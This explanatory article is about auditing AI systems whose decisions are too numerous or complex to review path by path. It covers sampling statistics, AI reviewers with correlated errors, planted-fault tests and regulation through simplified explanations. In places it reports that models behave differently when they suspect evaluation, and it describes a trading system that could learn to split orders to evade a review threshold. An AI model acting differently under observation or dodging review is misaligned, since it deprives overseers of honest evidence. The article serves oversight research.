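# Auditing AI systems that explore more options than people can review

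## Why some AI decisions cannot be reviewed path by path

In an audit, an independent examiner compares evidence about a system with a stated standard and reports a conclusion. Accountants have long audited company books, and researchers, regulators and specialist firms now try to audit AI systems that set prices, grant loans, place trades and run company processes. Many of these systems reach a decision by searching through far more possibilities than any person could inspect, or by applying a procedure they learned from more examples than any person could read. People disagree about what an auditor can still establish about such systems, especially whether anyone can oversee a decision without retracing how the system reached it.

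Even a delivery plan for 20 stops has too many possible routes for a person to review. A van can visit 20 addresses in 20 × 19 × … × 1 different orders, or about 2.4 × 10^18. Reading one order a second without stopping would take about 77 billion years, more than five times the age of the universe. Yet the finished plan is a one-page list of 20 addresses, and a dispatcher can check in a few minutes that every customer appears on it once.

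A routing program does not go through all the orders either. If only distance counts, it can use a textbook method called dynamic programming. Among all the routes that visit the same set of addresses and end at the same one, the program keeps only the shortest. For 20 stops, this leaves about 10.5 million combinations of a set and a last address, and requires about 100 million comparisons, which a laptop finishes in a second or so. This does little to help a human reader, who would need four months to read the entries for one van on one morning, even at one a second, day and night.

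### Three quantities that outgrow the reviewers

A decision path is the sequence of options a system considers and steps it takes to reach one decision. Audit capacity is the number of decisions or steps that the available reviewers can examine properly in a given time. A system can exceed that capacity by considering too many options, making too many decisions or taking too many steps within one decision, and any one of these is enough.

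A typical driver for the parcel company UPS makes about 120 stops a day, and the possible sequences far outnumber the nanoseconds since the Earth formed, according to Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*. Even 26 stops would have more possible sequences than that. *The shortest distance between two points?* (Noyes, 2014) gives a range of 120 to 175 stops a day. UPS built ORION, a routing program, to choose among the possible sequences.

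Each plan is still short, but there are many of them. When INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, gave UPS a prize in 2016, it reported that ORION would serve 55,000 drivers by the end of that year. If each driver gets one plan a day and a reviewer spends one minute on each, reading a day's plans takes about 917 hours, or a full eight-hour day for 115 people. In one minute, a reviewer could notice a missing customer but not a poor route.

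Some decisions also take many steps to reach. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools over many steps to pursue a goal, and it leaves a transcript of what it did. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines one run in which an agent had to turn a research brief into a finished machine-learning paper. The main agent made 554 tool calls and handed work to sub-agents 79 times. The run produced almost 13 million tokens (words or fragments of words), 89% of them in the delegated work. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 650 hours, or 16 working weeks, to read it. Pilditch and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, describe a "human attention bottleneck" in which reviewers' time cannot grow in proportion to the volume of transcripts and the pace of new models.

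What a reviewer can do depends on whether there are too many options or too many plans. If the AI chose one short plan from a huge number of options, the reviewer can check just the plan. A random sample can be checked when there are thousands of similar plans. The research paper is harder to review because someone who sees only the polished manuscript may miss fabricated data or invented citations.

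### Optimisers and opacity

An optimiser is a system that selects actions or outputs because they score well on some objective, whether by explicit search or by a procedure it learned in training. In a routing program, for example, programmers specify total distance as the objective, and the program compares routes by it. The chess engine Stockfish compares moves in a similar way, going through several million positions a second, according to SPEC's *706.stockfish_r*, the documentation for a processor test that runs the engine. The version used in the test scores a position by hand-written rules when one side is clearly winning, and by a neural network when the game is close. An engineer can print out the moves it searched, but the score at the end of each line may come from the network's many numerical weights.

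*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) uses a narrower definition, under which a system is an optimiser only if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Whether a system is an optimiser therefore depends on its internal structure rather than its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it is not an optimiser because its designer did the searching. Image classifiers are generally not optimisers either, since the training process searched through possible weights and the finished network only applies the result.

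Training can also produce a network that runs its own search, with an objective that no programmer wrote. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and it would behave the same way in those mazes in either case.

The wider definition is more useful for auditing, because a pricing network can push prices towards higher profit whether or not anything inside it resembles a search. But explicit search and learned procedures give auditors different evidence. An engineer can make a routing program log the options it compared and can point to the line of code that holds the objective. A learned procedure comes with no list of options or written objective, and finding out whether a given network searches at all requires interpretability research.

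A system is opaque when its overseer cannot follow how its inputs lead to its outputs. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) traces opacity to three sources. A company may keep its system secret. The overseer may lack the training to read code. Or the system may operate at such a scale, and so differently from human reasoning, that even an expert with all the code and data cannot follow it. A court order or a confidentiality agreement can overcome secrecy, and a regulator can hire people who read code, but neither measure reduces the 13 million tokens or billion weights a reviewer would have to follow. An auditor may meet all three obstacles in one company, so they should be slow to accept "nobody could understand it" as a reason for withholding documents.

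### What an audit is, and which systems need one

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes an audit as systematic, independent and based on evidence, usually with standards set beforehand. The choice of standard can decide the result. The paper cites an audit by the news organisation ProPublica of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica found racial bias, and the program's maker replied that the scores were fair by a different measure. ProPublica compared scores with defendants' later records, so it did not need to retrace how the program arrived at any one score.

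Monitoring, evaluation and explanation are different activities, but all can supply evidence for an audit. An operator who monitors a system watches it run and steps in when something looks wrong, but need not report a conclusion to anyone. An evaluator measures what a system can do or tends to do, often with no pass mark. An explanation describes how an output came about, and may come from the company being audited. Verma and colleagues hold that a system need not be inherently transparent or explainable to be auditable, as long as documents, logs and access let someone test it against the standard, though they add that transparency and explanation help a good deal. They also report that outsiders tend to distrust a company's audits of itself, partly because companies rarely publish the results.

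Financial auditing has the most settled rules on what an audit promises. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes them for auditors of listed companies. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1000*, the auditor must be independent of the company, gather sufficient and appropriate evidence, and either express an opinion on the accounts or state that no opinion is possible. The opinion offers reasonable assurance, defined as "not absolute assurance, but a high level of assurance". Accounts that receive a clean opinion may therefore still contain errors, including undetected ones.

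An AI system is economically decisive when its decisions move money or opportunities at scale and are hard to reverse. ORION clearly moves money, since INFORMS put its cost at $250 million and its expected savings at $300–400 million a year. But a single route is easy to reverse, because a bad one wastes only part of a driver's day and the driver gets a new one the next morning. An executed trade, a refused mortgage, or a flaw in the software an AI company uses to train its next model is harder to correct. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out that the company may have to train the model again after such a flaw, and may never detect it.

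A shortage of reviewers will not necessarily slow the spread of such systems. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing gets cheaper, with the cost of verifying the result, which stays high because it takes human time. They argue that chat and image tools spread early because users could check the output in seconds. When a task is cheap to automate but unaffordable to verify, a firm can still gain by deploying the system unchecked, while other people bear part of the risk. Their model is theoretical and does not measure how much work is already in that position, but the incentive it describes does not depend on unusual assumptions.

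### The central argument

The case against overseeing such systems is short:

1. The system considers more paths than people can review.
2. People can oversee a decision only if they have reviewed its path.
3. So people cannot oversee the system's decisions.

The conclusion follows if a path includes the options the system considered and dropped as well as the one it chose. For ORION, premise 1 then follows from arithmetic. The research agent's transcript is more than its readers can review, even without the options the agent never wrote down. The dispute is over premise 2.

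Reviewing the path to a decision is useful because the same output can come from a sound path or an unsound one, and for some purposes the difference is crucial. A lender who refuses an applicant because of her race, for example, has broken the law even if her finances would have justified a refusal. In the United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala argues that judging outcomes is "no longer sufficient" when systems decide faster than any court could review, and that oversight has to enter the process. He concedes that human institutions have always been opaque, but says that people can question a flawed human judgement, appeal against it and sometimes overturn it. Bodkin and colleagues go further and call approval of AI-written work without comprehension "meaningless". They expect the volume of output to overwhelm reviewers long before any of it exceeds what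 an expert could understand.

Pilditch and colleagues laid out the research agent's activities on a timeline and found much operational work and manuscript writing, but little sign of a sustained stage of forming hypotheses. The agent's path revealed how it had divided its effort, which a reader would not have learned from the finished paper.

But none of these writers asks anyone to review every path. Marwala wants technical audits, meaningful explanations for the people affected and clear rules on who is responsible. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors select some pieces of work and question the staff responsible, who must explain the design and implementation without AI help. If the staff fail, the work stops until they remedy the failure, but they don't have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour. Pilditch and colleagues used language models to label the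 transcript and linked each label to its source, so that a reviewer could look up the relevant passages. They warn that the labels can be wrong even when several models agree.

Financial auditors have long worked without premise 2. Suppose a bank's managers estimate how much the bank will lose on bad loans. The estimate rests on judgement, and the auditor cannot retrace the managers' thinking. PCAOB's *AS 2501* permits three approaches, alone or in combination. The auditor can test the company's process, meaning its methods, data and significant assumptions; develop an independent estimate to compare with the managers' figure; or look at later events, such as how many borrowers stopped paying. If an assumption depends on what the managers intend to do, the auditor considers their record of carrying out stated intentions, their written plans, their stated reasons and their ability to act.

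A note in the same standard partly supports premise 2 by requiring that an understanding of the company's process inform the auditor's choice of approach. But a process is a general method, so an auditor can understand it without knowing the path that led to a particular decision. For example, an auditor can know how a bank estimates its losses without knowing every figure a manager tried and rejected for one estimate.

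The comparison with financial auditing applies only partly to AI. An auditor can question a manager, whose assumptions are often in writing and whose career can end over a false statement. A neural network's assumptions may not exist in any readable form, and its track record is weaker evidence when the company replaces the model every few months. The PCAOB notes that later events become less reliable as evidence as more time passes, because conditions are more likely to have changed. Financial auditing therefore refutes premise 2 as a general rule about oversight, but it doesn't settle whether any method could serve the same purpose for an opaque optimiser.

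There are several alternatives to reviewing every path. Reviewers can examine a random sample of decisions and estimate how many of the rest are faulty. A regulator can rely on an explainer, a tool that produces a simplified description of a complex model's behaviour. Some programs can issue a certificate, extra output that lets a simple, trusted checker confirm a result without repeating the search. An economist can test a system's objective from recorded data by estimating how much better a seller would have done with a different pricing rule. Interpretability researchers can look inside a network for the computation that produced its output. After a decision takes effect, investigators can use the records to find out what happened and who must answer for it. A company or regulator can also set limits in advance, such as a maximum trade size, that apply whatever option the system finds.

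## What reviewing a sample of decisions can show

Reviewers can estimate a system's fault rate from a random sample using only the number of decisions they read and the number of faults they found. The calculation is the same for a routing program, a neural network or a team of clerks, so it could let people oversee a system without following its decision paths.

A payments company might use an AI system to approve or refuse 10 million card payments a day. If each review takes five minutes, about five staff can properly review 500 of these decisions a day. A decision is faulty if it breaks the company's written rules, for example by refusing a valid payment.

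### How much a clean sample rules out

If a share p of the day's decisions is faulty, one random decision is sound with probability 1 − p, and 500 random decisions are all sound with probability (1 − p)^500. If 1% of decisions were faulty, reviewers would get a clean sample less than once in 100 days, so a clean sample is strong evidence against a rate that high. If 0.1% were faulty, they would get a clean sample on about 61% of days, so it is very weak evidence against that rate.

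Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. They look for the fault rate at which a clean sample of n decisions would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for samples of more than about 30 the limit is close to 3/n. For 500 clean reviews, it is 0.6%, or 60,000 faulty payments a day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the reviewers cannot rule out 60,000 from one clean day.

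| Clean reviews | Days at 500 a day | 95% limit on the fault rate | Faulty decisions a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0.6% | 60,000 |
| 15,000 | 30 | 0.02% | 2,000 |
| 182,500 | 365 | 0.0016% | 160 |
| 300,000 | 600 | 0.001% | 100 |

To rule out a fault rate of 1 in 100,000, the company must review about 300,000 decisions without finding a fault, which takes 600 days. At that rate, the system makes 100 faulty decisions a day, and the daily sample includes one about once every 200 days. If reviewers find one fault among 500 decisions, their best estimate of the fault rate is 0.2%, and the upper limit rises to about 0.95%.

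The limit on the fault rate barely depends on how many decisions the system makes. Five hundred clean reviews would also give a limit of 0.6% for a company that makes 100,000 payments a day, but as many as 600 of those payments could be faulty. As a system makes more decisions, the same review team can give the same assurance about the rate, but undetected faults may affect more people.

### Assumptions that an optimiser can break

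The calculation assumes that the sample is random, that reviewers recognise every fault in it, and that the review does not change how the system behaves. If reviewers pool decisions from several days, it also assumes that the system behaves the same way throughout.

An auditor can make the sample random by drawing it from a complete log instead of accepting files that the company selects. Missing reviews can still make the results misleading. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a project in which an audit stopped running without producing a failure. Another report in the same project calculated its pass rate only from the checks that produced results, which left missing checks out of the total. If the payments company assigns 600 reviews and gets back 500, none of which found a problem, someone has to find out what happened to the other 100.

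The limit from a single day's sample holds even if the system's behaviour changes during the day, because the day's 10 million decisions are already fixed when the reviewers draw from them. But 600 days of samples with no faults limit only the average rate over the whole period. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the 6 billion decisions from those days would include 60,000 faults. All of them could fall on one day, and that day's sample would still have a 5% chance of containing none. Replacing the model also restarts the count. A company that does so every 90 days never collects more than 45,000 reviews of one version, enough to rule out a rate of about 1 in 15,000, or 670 faulty payments a day.

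Optimisers are especially likely to break the assumption that review doesn't change behaviour. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, an independent AI lab, reported that frontier models behave differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when they thought the user worked at an AI lab. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need a way to sample a model when it "doesn't think that you're looking".

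The payments company can do this by drawing its sample after the decisions have taken effect, so that nothing in a payment reveals whether anyone will review it. Retraining is harder to guard against. If the company trains the next version of the system on the reviewers' verdicts, training rewards whatever the reviewers approve, including faulty decisions they fail to recognise. Reviewers could then find fewer faults in their samples while the actual fault rate stays the same or rises.

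### How many faults people recognise

If reviewers recognise a fraction d of the faults they see, they report a clean sample with probability (1 − dp)^n, and the limit on the fault rate becomes (1 − 0.05^(1/n))/d, or about 3/(dn). If they recognise half, the limit after 500 clean reviews is 1.2%, or 120,000 faulty payments a day. If nobody knows d, a clean sample sets no limit, because reviewers who recognise no faults report every sample as clean.

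The detection rate depends partly on what reviewers see. To recognise a loan refusal based on race, for example, a reviewer would need evidence of how the lender reached that decision, or a comparison with many similar applicants. For faults of this kind, sampling can reduce the number of paths people have to review, but they still have to review some.

Governments often require a person to oversee automated decisions without asking how often that person catches errors. Ben Green of the University of Michigan examines 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022). He finds that they depend on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests they can't. People show automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. When they override the machine, they often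 make the outcome worse, and neither training nor explanations reliably solve the problem. Green worries that a human overseer can make a flawed system look legitimate without improving it.

The studies behind that conclusion are older than today's AI systems, but the working conditions Green describes persist. Hindi (2025) quotes him in *Green*, a news item from his university, as saying that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

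*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose reviewers came under this kind of pressure. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output within 12 months. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before merging them into the product. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average number of pull requests a month rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

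The number of changes grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People also commented less often when they did review. The share of all changes that received a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved silently stayed at about half. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before.

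None of this led to a visible increase in bad outcomes. Reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) fell slightly as a share of the total. After an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the following two weeks. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, but it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of changes that never merged rose from 9% to 15%.

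These figures make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but they are weak evidence about the fault rate. A revert happens only after someone finds a problem, so the revert rate depends on the number of faulty changes and the chance that anyone discovers them. If less thorough review halved that chance, an unchanged revert rate would mean twice as many changes were faulty. The merge rate is even less informative, because a lenient reviewer merges more. He and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and add that their measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain.

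Their data also offer some evidence that people took AI-written code seriously. AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. The data come from one company with unlimited AI budgets, where developers chose when to start using the tools. But Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in leading open-source AI projects, where code output rose while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line.

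### When a few faults do most of the harm

A fault rate counts every faulty decision equally, however much damage the decision does. Suppose the payments system makes 50,000 minor errors a day that cost $10 each, and 10 errors that cost $1 million each. The 10 large errors make up 0.02% of the faults but 95% of the losses. A random daily sample of 500 decisions would contain two or three minor errors on average, but a large one only about once every 2,000 days, or five and a half years.

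Risk-based sampling assigns more reviews to decisions that could do more harm. For example, the company could review the 400 largest payments each day and draw the other 100 reviews at random from the rest. If all 10 of the million-dollar errors are among the 400 largest payments, the reviewers will see them all. But they will know less about ordinary payments, because 100 reviews that find no faults only put an upper limit of 3% on the fault rate there.

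The company can still estimate an overall fault rate if it knows each decision's chance of selection. Here the reviewers read every large payment but only about 1 in 100,000 of the others, so each fault in the random sample stands for about 100,000 faults, while each fault among the large payments counts once. Because a single fault in the random sample can change the estimate greatly, the company should report the two groups separately. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) similarly proposes that AI companies using AI in their own research track defects in randomly selected AI outputs. They would report how many outputs had defects and how long each defect went undiscovered, broken down by severity, and record whether a person had reviewed each output. With those records, He and colleagues could have told whether there were fewer faults or whether fewer were being discovered.

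Risk-based sampling works only if something in the log predicts the harm. The amount of a payment predicts financial loss well, but it is a poor predictor of whether a refusal will leave a traveller stranded abroad. An AI system may also learn to avoid review. If reviewers look only at trades above $1 million and often block them, a trading system rewarded for completing orders could learn to split large orders into smaller ones. Reviewing a random sample of trades below the threshold would give the company its best chance of noticing this.

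Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which staff must explain AI-written work. These audits also rely on risk-based selection. Auditors use their judgement to choose important pieces of work, so even a series of passes can't be used to estimate how much of the remaining work the staff understand. But the prospect of being audited may improve the work. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

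### An AI reviewer that reads everything

The payments company could also add an AI reviewer that reads all 10 million of the day's decisions. Suppose it catches 90% of faults and wrongly flags 0.1% of sound decisions. If 1 in 100,000 decisions is faulty, the day's decisions include 100 faults. The AI reviewer would flag 90 of them, along with about 10,000 sound decisions, so fewer than 1% of the decisions it flags would be faulty.

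Even so, the alarms help human reviewers find far more faults. If the five reviewers check 500 randomly chosen alarms a day and recognise every fault they see, they find about 4.5 faults a day, roughly 900 times the 0.005 a day they would find by sampling from all decisions.

When faults are rare, the improvement is approximately the AI reviewer's detection rate divided by its false-alarm rate, here 0.9/0.001, or 900 times. Halving the detection rate would reduce this to 450 times, while raising the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1% instead would reduce it to 90 times. A company choosing between AI reviewers should therefore check false-alarm rates as closely as detection rates, although many published tests report only detection rates.

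Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, measured both on difficult cases. They took 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's standard tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong using stricter tests and their own check. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every change at three levels of effort. More effort helped, but even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong changes, and the worst accepted 78%. Across all settings, the models rejected 41% of the wrong changes and 9% of the correct ones. At those rates, the payments company would improve on random sampling about fivefold instead of 900-fold.

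The comparison is harsh, because every wrong change in the test was already good enough to pass the benchmark. Some of the labels are also open to dispute, because the original request may not have required the behaviour that the failing test checks for 32 of the 55 wrong changes. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses AI reviewers, though the results are mostly unfavourable to such products. When the reviewers rejected a wrong change, they usually named the actual defect, which would save time for a person following up.

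Cost limits the idea too. At the average prices in the test, 10 million reviews would cost about $46,000 a day with Haiku, the cheapest model, and about $860,000 a day with Opus, the most expensive. A card payment takes far less reading than a code change, so the actual cost should be lower, but a company might still decide to have the AI read only some of its decisions.

### Faults that the reviewer shares with the system

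The AI reviewer in the example misses 10 faults a day, and people who read only its alarms will not see them. The company must therefore also review a random sample of the decisions that raised no alarm, even though this sets only a weak limit on how many faults could have been missed.

The AI reviewer may also miss far more than 10% of the faults that matter most. Suppose that 50 of the 100 daily faults arise because the payments system and the AI reviewer both learned from the same out-of-date list of valid cards. The AI reviewer flags 45 of the other 50 faults but none of these. People then find about 2.2 faults a day instead of 4.5. The number of alarms falls only from 10,090 to 10,045, which is too small a change for anyone to notice, and the 50 shared faults recur every day.

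*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that AI code review is prone to this problem. An AI reviewer with no separate statement of what the code should do can only check the code against itself. If the reviewer comes from the same model family as the system that wrote the code, it is also likely to have the same blind spots, so its review adds little. Two checks that each miss 10% of faults would together miss 1% if their misses were independent, but still 10% if they missed the same faults.

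A second AI reviewer would be much more useful if its errors were independent of the first's. Suppose the company adds one with the same error rates as the first, and people look only at decisions that both flag. If the two err independently, they jointly flag 81 of the 100 faults and only about 10 sound decisions, so people can read every joint alarm and find all 81 faults. If the second makes exactly the same errors as the first, people still face 10,090 alarms and find 4.5 faults a day.

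Real models lie between those extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. Some of the excess may come from wrong options that would tempt anyone. But more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

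Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade other models. The grading model marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. In the payments example, the equivalent would be an AI reviewer that approves a refusal because it would have refused the payment too.

Newer models have not escaped the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges to pick the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted answers. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the researchers calculate an equivalent number of independent judges:

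n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges built from small, openly available models had an average error correlation of 0.21, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their error correlation was 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Using judges from different companies did not help much, because errors were about as correlated between companies as within one.

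Mixing strong and weak judges made their errors more independent. When Hossain and colleagues added five of the small judges to six frontier ones, the equivalent number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges from different companies. The equivalent number describes how much statistical uncertainty remains, not how often a majority will be right. A company that adds a weaker reviewer for variety should therefore test whether the combination finds more faults.

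Switching to a different type of AI does not guarantee independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and two decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. Shared training could be the cause, but so could disagreement among the human raters who supplied the reference scores. Some apparent shared errors may therefore be cases where the reference score is doubtful.

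A model can also catch some of its own mistakes. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports a test on 89 pieces of AI-written code that a formal proof tool had shown to be insecure. When asked to check their own code for security flaws, the models caught 70 of the 89 and missed 19 (21%). The request told them what kind of fault to look for, and the test could not measure false alarms because all the code was insecure. Still, the result suggests that even a reviewer identical to the system under review can be useful if it gets specific instructions.

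### Planting known faults

An auditor can measure a detection rate by planting known faults and counting how many the reviewers find. The payments company could slip 20 invented faulty decisions a day into the 500 that its staff review, without carrying any of them out. After 30 days, the staff would have reviewed 600 planted faults, enough to estimate a detection rate of around 80% to within about three percentage points. The company could test the AI reviewer with thousands of planted faults in an afternoon.

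In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best, GPT-5.5, found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Running the same model three times turned up nothing new, but all the systems together found 93. The systems clearly differ in which errors they notice, but their misses are far from independent. If the 11 systems in the main results had missed errors independently, together they would almost certainly have found all 100.

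All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. A reviewer auditing decisions may likewise have to notice that the system never requested a document or never considered an option.

A detection rate from planted faults depends partly on the choices of the person who planted them. Litvak's first batch of errors was so easy that the models found them quickly, and the final batch took several rounds of revision. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors at several levels of severity in astrophysics and machine-learning papers, and for almost every system the average detection rate rose from the subtle errors to the blatant ones. Detection also varied by type of error. In the astrophysics papers, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer found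 53% of the numerical errors but only 9% of the faulty citations. A company that reports a single detection rate may therefore hide the kind of fault its reviewer is worst at finding. Nobody knows whether Litvak's mix of errors resembles the mix in real papers.

Auditors can make planted defects more realistic by copying real ones. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a test with 65 planted defects, 11 of which came from objections raised during the project's own analyses. The test also included 69 harmless changes to measure false rejections, which Litvak's test could not do. The researchers found that choosing a reviewer meant trading missed defects against false rejections.

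For some faults, a simple program does better than AI reviewers. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) gave a rule-based checker and two AI judges the same evidence, which contained 553 planted faults in research claims. The checker found all 553, while the judges found 342 and 319. But someone has to define the faults in rules that a program can apply, and the program will miss faults that no rule covers.

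Auditors also can't use planted faults to learn about kinds of failure that nobody has imagined. Random samples can contain such failures, but only after they have happened. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, gave Krywko this reason for doubting the value of having people evaluate random AI interactions.

No planted-fault test has yet established how many more faults a review misses when the reviewing model is related to the model that did the work. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) studied public records of AI tools reviewing AI-written code but could not answer this question, because the records rarely identify the underlying models or the true defects. The paper proposes planting known defects in realistic code changes and giving the same changes to a reviewer built on the model that wrote the code, one built on a related model and one built on an independent model.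 The differences in their detection rates would measure the effect of shared blind spots.

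## Regulating a model known only through a simplified explanation

Reviewers who read loan refusals one at a time can miss that a lender refuses one ethnic group more often than another, so a regulator has to examine the credit-scoring model as a whole. If the model is opaque, the regulator may get only a simplified explanation, such as a list of the five variables that affect scores most.

A regulator who has only a simplified explanation of a model faces partial opacity, knowing some true things about it but not everything. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, worked out mathematically what a regulator can achieve in that position, then tested their answer on American credit records. If they are right, a regulator can improve a model's decisions without reviewing how it reached any of them.

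### What the regulator sees and what it controls

Suppose a financial regulator oversees a lender. Economists call the regulator the principal and the lender, which makes the choices, the agent. The lender has data x on each applicant and builds a function f that predicts the chance of repayment, f(x). Let y be 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if not. The lender wants accurate predictions, so it chooses the f that minimises the average of (y − f(x))². The regulator wants accuracy too, but it also cares about something the lender ignores, such as the gap between two ethnic groups' average predictions. The function the lender would choose freely, f_L, therefore differs from the regulator's ideal, f_R.

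The regulator cannot read f. It sees only a linear regression of the model's predictions on a small set of variables S, such as past late payments and the average credit limit. The regression splits the function into two parts:

f(x) = β·x_S + r(x)

The first part of the model is a weighted sum of the chosen variables, with weights β. The remainder, r(x), is everything else the model does, and the regulator never sees it. The regulator can require particular weights. Blattner and colleagues prove that the lender then does best by adopting those weights and keeping the remainder it would have chosen without the requirement.

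In one of their examples, a manager builds a program that scores job applicants by whether they have a degree and whether their CV has gaps. The most accurate program deducts 10 points for a gap. Women have more gaps on average, and the company wants men's and women's scores to be closer, so it would prefer to deduct 6. If the explanation covers only degrees, the company can set the weight on a degree, but the manager will still deduct 10 points for a gap.

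### Three policies, and when a ban is best

The regulator could ban complex models and allow only a weighted sum of a few variables, which it can read in full. The regulator would then control everything the model does, but the model would leave out useful information.

The regulator could also allow complex models and set the weights in the explanation. A general explainer uses the variables that best summarise the model's overall behaviour, as most available tools are designed to do. A targeted explainer uses the variables that best predict where the regulator and the lender disagree. If the regulator is worried about an ethnic gap, these are the variables that best predict an applicant's ethnic group, even if they are poor predictors of repayment.

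A ban is better for the regulator than an explainer when

min E[(f_R(x) − β·x_S)²] < min E[(f_L(x) − f_R(x) − β·x_S)²]

where E is the average over applicants, and each side uses the weights β that make it smallest. The left side measures how badly a simple model reproduces the regulator's ideal. The right side measures how much of the disagreement between regulator and lender the explanation fails to capture. The set of variables S can differ between the two sides.

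In the hiring example, the company wants to deduct 6 points for gaps. A ban on everything except degrees would deduct nothing, which is 6 points too few. A complex program with an explanation that covers only degrees would deduct 10, which is 4 too many, so the company should allow the complex program. If the company wanted to deduct only 2 points, the ban would be off by 2 points and the complex program by 8, so it should choose the ban.

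An explanation that covered CV gaps would let the company set that penalty itself, and the conflict would disappear. But a general explainer might cover degrees instead. If half of the applicants have a degree, 30% have a gap, and the two effects are equally large, degrees account for more of the variation in scores because applicants differ more in whether they have one.

Some differences between the two parties create no conflict. For example, a hospital may buy a screening program that its maker developed for a different mix of patients. If the maker has enough data on every kind of patient, and the program is flexible enough to predict correctly for all of them, it suits both mixes, and forcing it to be simple would only make it worse.

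In a 2024 revision, Blattner and colleagues conclude more cautiously that a ban is inefficient as long as the conflict of interest is limited and complex models outperform simple ones by enough. The policies also apply at different times. In *Regulating Algorithms*, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024) distinguish the stage a rule targets from the stage when someone checks compliance. A ban restricts the lender before it trains a model, whereas a regulator can apply an explainer only after training, ideally before the lender starts using the model.

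### A test on credit cards

Blattner and colleagues used records of about 300,000 people who opened a credit card in 2012. They trained models on 80% of the records and tested them on the rest. The complex model used 518 variables to predict whether a person would default within two years. It was made of boosted trees, many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. No model used ethnicity, but the researchers inferred it from names and addresses to measure the gap between the majority and minority groups.

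The explainers and the simple models each used five variables. A hypothetical lender approved everyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%.

| Policy | Approval gap (percentage points) | Gap in average score (percentage points) | Variation in repayment explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex model, no constraint | 4.55 | 10.1 | 28% |
| Simple model, lender's choice | 1.79 | 6.2 | 15% |
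| Simple model, regulator's choice | 1.00 | 3.5 | 12% |
| Complex model, general explainer | 0.87 | 4.6 | 21% |
| Complex model, targeted explainer | 0.04 | 4.0 | 21% |

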